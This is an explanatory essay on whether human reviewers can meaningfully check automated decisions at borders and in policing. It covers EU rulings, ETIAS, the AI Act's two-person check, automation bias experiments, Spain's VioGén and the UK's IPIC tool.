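Two British cases show where the ruling might not help. With the Home Office's visa streaming tool, a court would have to decide whether officers who examined some files more closely were drawing strongly on the tool's score or just finding more reasons to refuse. In the English-test affair, the ruling would probably not have covered the testing company's labels, because two people listened to the recordings before the company assigned them.

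Even where the ruling applies, EU or national law can still authorise automated decisions such as the score if it provides suitable safeguards, such as a right to have a person reconsider the result. The ruling interprets a law that does not govern police work, but the separate EU directive on police data contains a similar restriction on solely automated decisions, so courts might well interpret it the same way.

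### ETIAS and the flagged application

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will issue travel permits to people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Britons. Applicants will fill in an online form and pay €20. Software will then compare their answers with police and migration databases, a watchlist of suspected criminals and terrorists, and a set of screening rules. The rules look for combinations of characteristics, such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, that officials associate with a security, migration or health risk.

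If nothing matches, the system issues the permit automatically. If there is a match, Frontex staff check whether it is genuine. They send genuine or doubtful matches to an official in one of the participating countries, who processes the application manually. The official normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application, though it can take longer if more documents or an interview are needed. Applicants who are refused a permit are told why and can appeal in the country that made the decision.

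Software can therefore approve an application by itself but cannot refuse one. This is sensible because a border guard still checks the traveller on arrival and can correct a mistaken approval. The American detention tool worked almost the opposite way after ICE changed it, since it could recommend detention but not release.

How much the official can do depends on what caused the flag. The ETIAS law forbids automatic refusals based on the screening rules and requires the official to assess each applicant individually. Individual assessment matters because the rules describe groups. If many young men from one city have overstayed, that is only weak evidence that a particular young man from there will. But the form may contain little else about him, so an official who wants to be fair will often need to ask for more evidence.

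The official has much less freedom when a database contains an order to refuse the applicant entry. They can check that the order concerns the right person, but if it does, they must refuse the permit. If the order is there because of another official's mistake, the manual review would not help the applicant, who would have to get the record corrected.

Nobody has yet tested these safeguards on real applicants. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported in mid-October that there was still no launch date and that a start in 2026 was unlikely.

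### The AI Act's two-person check

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies many border systems as high-risk. These include lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. These also include systems that identify people at borders, but not those that only verify travel documents.

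Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and ignore or reverse their results. The agency using the system must assign this review to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply even if the software only assists an official who makes the final decision.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. This includes cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, but not e-gates. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whereas an American agent using Mobile Fortify can judge a match alone.

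A second person helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of them:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

But if both look at the same blurry photograph of two similar men, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the share could be close to 20%.

The two-person check has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a government could exempt its own border guards by passing a law. The exemption would help small crossings with only one officer on duty at night, where travellers would otherwise have to wait for a second. But a 20-minute delay is worth accepting to avoid a wrongful detention. Governments could limit the exemption to minor steps, such as asking a traveller questions,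 and keep the two-person check before a refusal or an arrest.

The Act also has a less obvious gap, because its preamble says the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Passenger screening that uses fixed criteria, as the Court demands, may therefore fall outside the Act. The 2022 judgment would still protect those passengers, but the Act's duties might not apply to a simple points system for visa applicants, even if it treated people as badly as a trained model would.

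### Which rules apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the dates in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rules for the category that includes border systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

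| Rule | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive, as the Court reads it | Review each flag and find grounds for reasonable suspicion before passing it on | In force |
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | Take a real part in the decision, unless a law with safeguards allows automation | In force |
| ETIAS | Decide on applications with genuine or doubtful matches | Not yet operating |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Oversee the system, with two people confirming remote biometric matches unless a law exempts the agency | From 2 December 2027 |

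The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a separate timetable for large EU databases such as ETIAS. It gave their operators until the end of 2030 to bring AI components in use before August 2027 into compliance. Someone could therefore encounter such a system at the border years before its operators have to comply.

### Do the rules reach officials who merely confirm?

The passenger data judgment addresses this problem most directly, because it specifies what the reviewer must look for. An official who forwards a flag without any grounds for suspicion breaks the rules, however long they spent on the file. SCHUFA depends more on the pattern of decisions, so it could apply to an agency whose officials nearly always follow a score. But an applicant who sees only one refusal would struggle to prove that pattern. The AI Act requires officials to have the training and authority to disagree, but officials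 who have both could still approve everything.

Agencies could make all three easier to enforce by publishing how often reviewers reject the software's results and what later happened to the people they did not clear. The rejection rate is known for passenger screening, and it is how people know that most of the flags were wrong. To report what happened later, the Passenger Information Units would need the police to tell them how their cases ended. Some forces told the Commission that they could not do this because of confidentiality, data protection or unfinished investigations. These objections are reasonable for individual files but much weaker for annual totals.

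## How well people check a machine's output

Rules that require human review assume that people can tell when software is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people a task, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording whether they follow it. People can accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice in favour of their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

People can die when operators trust a machine too much or wrongly reject its output. In 2003 American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this to errors in the software that tracked and identified aircraft, and to an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According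 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Who defers to the machine

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right about half the time, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether this adviser had supposedly had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

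People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They deferred to the AI more often in the harder rounds, and women did so slightly more often than men. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Among well-tested advisers, people followed the human most, but among advisers still in training they preferred the AI, perhaps because they expected a half-trained human to make more mistakes.

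The researchers also measured how familiar people were with AI, what they knew about it, and how much they had used it. They estimated how often people with different backgrounds would change their answer after AI advice:

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

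Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little background know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. The fall among the most knowledgeable participants is less certain than it looks in the table, because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who can hardly do the task has good reason to follow an AI described as well tested, and participants could not have known that its advice was random. Among people who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

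### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the plane was enough to find the answer.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and trust in AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

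Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and gives their number as 1,592 for the civilians. But each civilian played five easy rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice:

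702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580.

The two numbers are almost the same, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a person's correct answer and the person kept it.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the civilians made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it, because the cadets were also much better at the practice task and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. Still, young people with some training resisted most of the wrong advice, at least in a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake.

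### When the advice fits a stereotype

In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in a second study, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made little difference whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

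When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, this pattern did not appear. A scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had recently shaken the Dutch government and may have made officials more careful.

At a border, this kind of bias could produce unfair results even if the software makes the same number of errors for each group. Suppose it wrongly flags 50 people from each of two nationalities. If reviewers clear 40 from the first group and 20 from the second, 10 innocent people remain under suspicion in the first and 30 in the second. The agency could truthfully report that its reviewers had cleared 60% of the false flags, and it would notice the disparity only if it compared the two groups.

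### Choosing between similar faces

Checking a face match is hard even for people who do it professionally. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. The software listed similar faces from a large database, and participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was among them. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces.

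Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The officers may have learned little from practice because they rarely found out about their mistakes. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2015, but the reviewer's job is not necessarily easier, since better software should also find more convincing lookalikes. An immigration agent using a phone in the street has a harder task than either group because the photograph is worse and there is less time.

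### Low scores and deaths in Spain

These experiments mostly measure how people respond to advice. They provide less evidence about people who fail to act because a system raised no alarm. Spain's VioGén system can lead to that kind of mistake. Spanish police have used it since 2007 when women report abuse by a partner or former partner. An officer enters details of the case, and the software rates the risk of further violence from negligible to extreme. Women at the top of the scale may get 24-hour police protection, while those near the bottom get much less.

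Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén risk score by hand, according to The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), but they reportedly accept the score about 95% of the time. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now. The figure is also weak evidence of automation bias, because officers supply the information the software uses. If an officer thinks a man is dangerous and records his threats accordingly, the score may already reflect the officer's opinion. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some officers rely on the software blindly and that few have training in gender-based violence.

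The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after the VioGén software had assessed the women's risk. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the software had given 55 of the women a negligible or low risk score. These scores were false negatives, because the women needed protection and the software had not marked them as a priority.

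It is tempting to conclude that software which gave 56% of the victims a low score must be useless. But the conclusion depends on how many women received each score. Here is an invented example:

| Score | Women assessed | Women killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| High | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 500 |

Two-thirds of the women killed had a low score, but women with a high score were ten times as likely to be killed. The software would give the police useful information, but they could not use it to identify which 20 of the 100,000 women would die.

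Police protection makes the death count even harder to interpret. If police guard a woman with a high score and her former husband stays away, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The count also omits the far larger number of women who survived further attacks. Killings are a tiny fraction of VioGén's cases, which had reached 600,000 by January 2020.

A better check is to compare how often women with each score suffer further violence. Spain's interior ministry says that 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported being harmed again. The group with the higher score did report more harm, but 14% is a lot for a risk that police call low, and some women will not have reported later attacks. A proper test would also need the figures for the higher scores and details of the protection each group received. The published research is fairly positive, but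 critics object that the researchers who did it worked on the tool with the government.

Some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score, because an abuser may treat a report to the police as a challenge. Police could give every woman who reports abuse some basic, inexpensive protection, such as new locks, and use the score only to decide who needs more. Lina, the woman in the BBC's report, had a medium score and was never a police priority. She had wanted to change the locks at her home. Her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key, and she died in the fire that followed.

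The woman being assessed often has information that neither the officer nor the software has. But *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, reports that only 35% of the women interviewed said they had been told their score. A woman who learns that police consider her at low risk can object and mention a threat she forgot or was afraid to report.

### When it is easier to agree

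An agency can also discourage disagreement by how it designs its forms. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents about IPIC, the British tool that recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. They also had more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The recommendations covered deportations, bail conditions and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain.

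Suppose accepting a recommendation takes two minutes and rejecting one takes ten. An official with 50 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, needs 100 minutes to accept them all, but 180 to reject the wrong ones and accept the rest. If managers judge officials by the number of cases they complete, an official who rejects the wrong recommendations will appear to perform worse than one who accepts everything.

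The Home Office has a reasonable motive for requiring officials to explain why they overruled the tool. Explanations can reveal the tool's faults, and they make it harder for officials to overrule it out of prejudice. But officials can also accept a recommendation out of carelessness or prejudice. It would be fairer to require a reason whenever an official decides to detain or deport someone, whatever the tool recommended. Some officials would paste in a stock phrase, but a judge or manager could at least see that they had.

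Figures on how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the extra work matters. Privacy International complained to a British regulator about the tool. In support of the complaint, representatives of some of the people affected said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons, and that the tool played a part in decisions about people in immigration detention. They had seen no evidence that anyone was told about it.

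The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude cases according to set conditions and suggest the next action to consider. The tool is meant to save staff time looking for cases. Fixed rules should make review easier, because the tool could show an official which condition a person met, but they don't help if the person's record is wrong. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. A recommendation based on a wrong record will still look correct to an official who checks only that record.

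### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. He says policies that rely on this oversight create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems and harder to hold vendors and policymakers responsible for the damage.

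An agency might buy a system that wrongly flags 1,000 travellers, and give its officers 30 seconds to check each one. Suppose the officers clear 200 and the agency detains the other 800. The vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that a human made every decision. The officers are left with the blame, although they had no say in the purchase or the time limit. The agency might never have got permission to buy the system without the promise of human review.

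Some experiments suggest that Green's first claim is too strong. The cadets resisted more than 90% of the wrong advice in easy rounds, and the Dutch participants did not trust algorithms more than experts. But his point about responsibility does not depend on that claim, because even reviewers who catch most errors can serve as an excuse for a system that makes far too many.

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied workers at an American child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though overruling the software required a supervisor's approval. Making a recommendation harder to reject, as the Home Office did, therefore does not always stop people from rejecting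 it, but these workers could also draw on what the caller had told them, which gave them a better chance of knowing when they should.

Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that their plan for overseeing it works, and then to win public approval before using it. This could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it assists, which would be a real drawback. But an agency can often test its reviewers in a few weeks on old cases where the right answer is known, and that is a reasonable requirement before it starts using software to detain people.

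### What reviewers need

Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they have enough time, independent information, authority, training and feedback. The evidence is probably strongest for independent information. The hotline workers had it. So did the staff who cancelled the false gun alarm in Baltimore County, because they could look at the boy's hand themselves.

Reviewers need time mainly to find and consider information that could show whether the machine is right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that time pressure may make people rely too much on software. But more time alone would not have helped the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each target, because listening to a man's voice for 20 minutes would not have shown whether he was a militant.

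A reviewer with authority can overrule the software without risking punishment or falling behind on a quota. Other people also have to respect the reviewer's decision, which did not happen in Baltimore County. Accountability can also help, since earlier research found that it reduces automation bias. But reviewers have to answer for accepting the software's output as well as for rejecting it, or they will protect themselves by agreeing.

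The results for the cadets and the facial examiners suggest that training works, but it needs to cover the task and the software's typical mistakes. A short general course on AI could make people defer to the software more, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little background in AI defer the most.

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet at a border. The officials who review European passenger data often never learn what the police found, and someone wrongly deported is no longer there to prove it was a mistake. Reviewers may also stop looking closely when software is consistently accurate, for example after seeing 500 correct flags in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with such systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

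Agencies can measure how well officers catch a machine's errors by planting some. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. An immigration service could mix 50 invented false flags into an officer's monthly work. If the officer rejects 35 of them, the service knows that this officer catches about 70% of such errors, and can show the officer the other 15. It should plant some correct flags too, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
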